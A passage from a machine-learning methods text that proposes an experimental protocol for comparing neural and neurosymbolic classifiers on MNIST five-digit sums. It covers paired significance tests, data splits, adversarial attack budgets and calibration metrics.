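measures the difference in standard errors. Suppose that on 2,000 groups one classifier makes 40 mistakes and the other 60, and that they share 30 of these. Then b = 30, c = 10 and z = 3.2. Treating the two results as unrelated samples would give only 2.0. This test covers chance in the choice of test groups but not in training. For that, one can train both classifiers on the same split of the data in each run, take the difference between them, and study how the differences vary across runs.

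To compare robustness at equal clean accuracy, an experimenter can give the less accurate classifier more training data until it catches up, or compare both at several training sizes and look for the point where their accuracies meet. Stopping the more accurate one early is riskier, since a half-trained network may have unusual weaknesses. The experimenter can also attack only the groups that both classifiers get right, which removes the effect of ordinary mistakes but may select easy images.

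### A protocol for five-digit sums

The purely neural classifier failed on five images, but this result does not show whether it lacked arithmetic, structure or data. The following experiment would distinguish between these explanations.

A fair comparison can reserve 5,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images for 1,000 validation groups of five. The other 55,000 images, used once each, give 11,000 training groups, and the 10,000 test images give 2,000 test groups. Regrouping the same training images gives larger training sets of 110,000 and 550,000 groups. The largest set contains each digit combination more than five times on average, so even a head with no built-in structure should learn the task if it originally failed because it had too few examples.

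All the classifiers share one backbone design:

| Classifier | Second stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural | Joins the features of five images and applies a two-layer learned head | Repeats the original comparison |
| Structured neural | Reads each image into ten outputs, adds them across images and applies a learned head | Supplies structure without arithmetic |
| Rule-trained neural | Plain head, with a training penalty when it disagrees with the sum of separately predicted digits | Supplies arithmetic only during training |
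| Exact neurosymbolic | Adds the digits with the exact formula above | Tests the rule without truncation |
| Top-k neurosymbolic | Scallop with k=3 | Shows the effect of discarded proofs |
| Shuffled neurosymbolic | Uses a random table in place of addition | Checks that the content of the rule matters |

A fair comparison uses the same loss on the final answer for every classifier, apart from the extra penalty in the rule-trained one. Each classifier gets 30 attempts to find good settings, judged only by the accuracy of its sums on the validation groups. The chosen settings are then run 20 times with new random starts. The experiment is repeated with ten labelled examples of each digit for every classifier, and those without digit outputs get temporary ones. All failed runs and the total computing time are recorded.

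A fair comparison measures the accuracy of the sums in each run and, where the network has digit outputs, digit accuracy with and without matching. The attack budgets are 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with 0.5 as a check. Every classifier is tested with a gradient attack on its final answer, an attack on its weakest image and a gradient-free attack, with the same number of steps and restarts. The attacks on the top-k classifier also use gradients from the exact formula. The results should include accuracy under the strongest combination and the attack success rate at each budget. For confidence, they should include the Brier score and ECE before and after recalibration, and a plot of accuracy against confidence with the number of predictions in each bin.

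The main test of the rule compares the exact neurosymbolic classifier with the structured neural one at a training size where their clean accuracies are within one point. The attack budget should be set at 0.03, and the smallest difference that matters at five points, before any results are examined. An average neurosymbolic lead of at least five points in accuracy under attack, with a 95% confidence interval above zero, would support the rule. An interval entirely below five points would favor the structured neural classifier, because structure alone would have provided nearly all the benefit. Any other result would leave the question open and require more runs.

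A person choosing a system needs a different comparison, between the neural and neurosymbolic classifiers that do best on the validation set at 11,000 groups. The same five-point threshold applies to clean accuracy and to accuracy under attack. The neurosymbolic classifier can win here even if the main test favours the neural side, for example because the structured network needs more data to reach the same accuracy. The neural classifier wins if it leads by five points. If the two are within five points of each other, the cheaper one is the better choice unless the user needs to inspect the digits.

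The remaining classifiers help explain the result. If the top-k version has a much worse Brier score than the exact one, and rescaling removes the difference, missing probability is the cause. If the rule-trained network matches the exact program under attack, the rule is useful during training and need not run afterwards. The shuffled version should score close to 6%, the score from always answering 22. If it does much better, it is getting information about the sums some other way, and the experimenter has to find out how before trusting the other comparisons.
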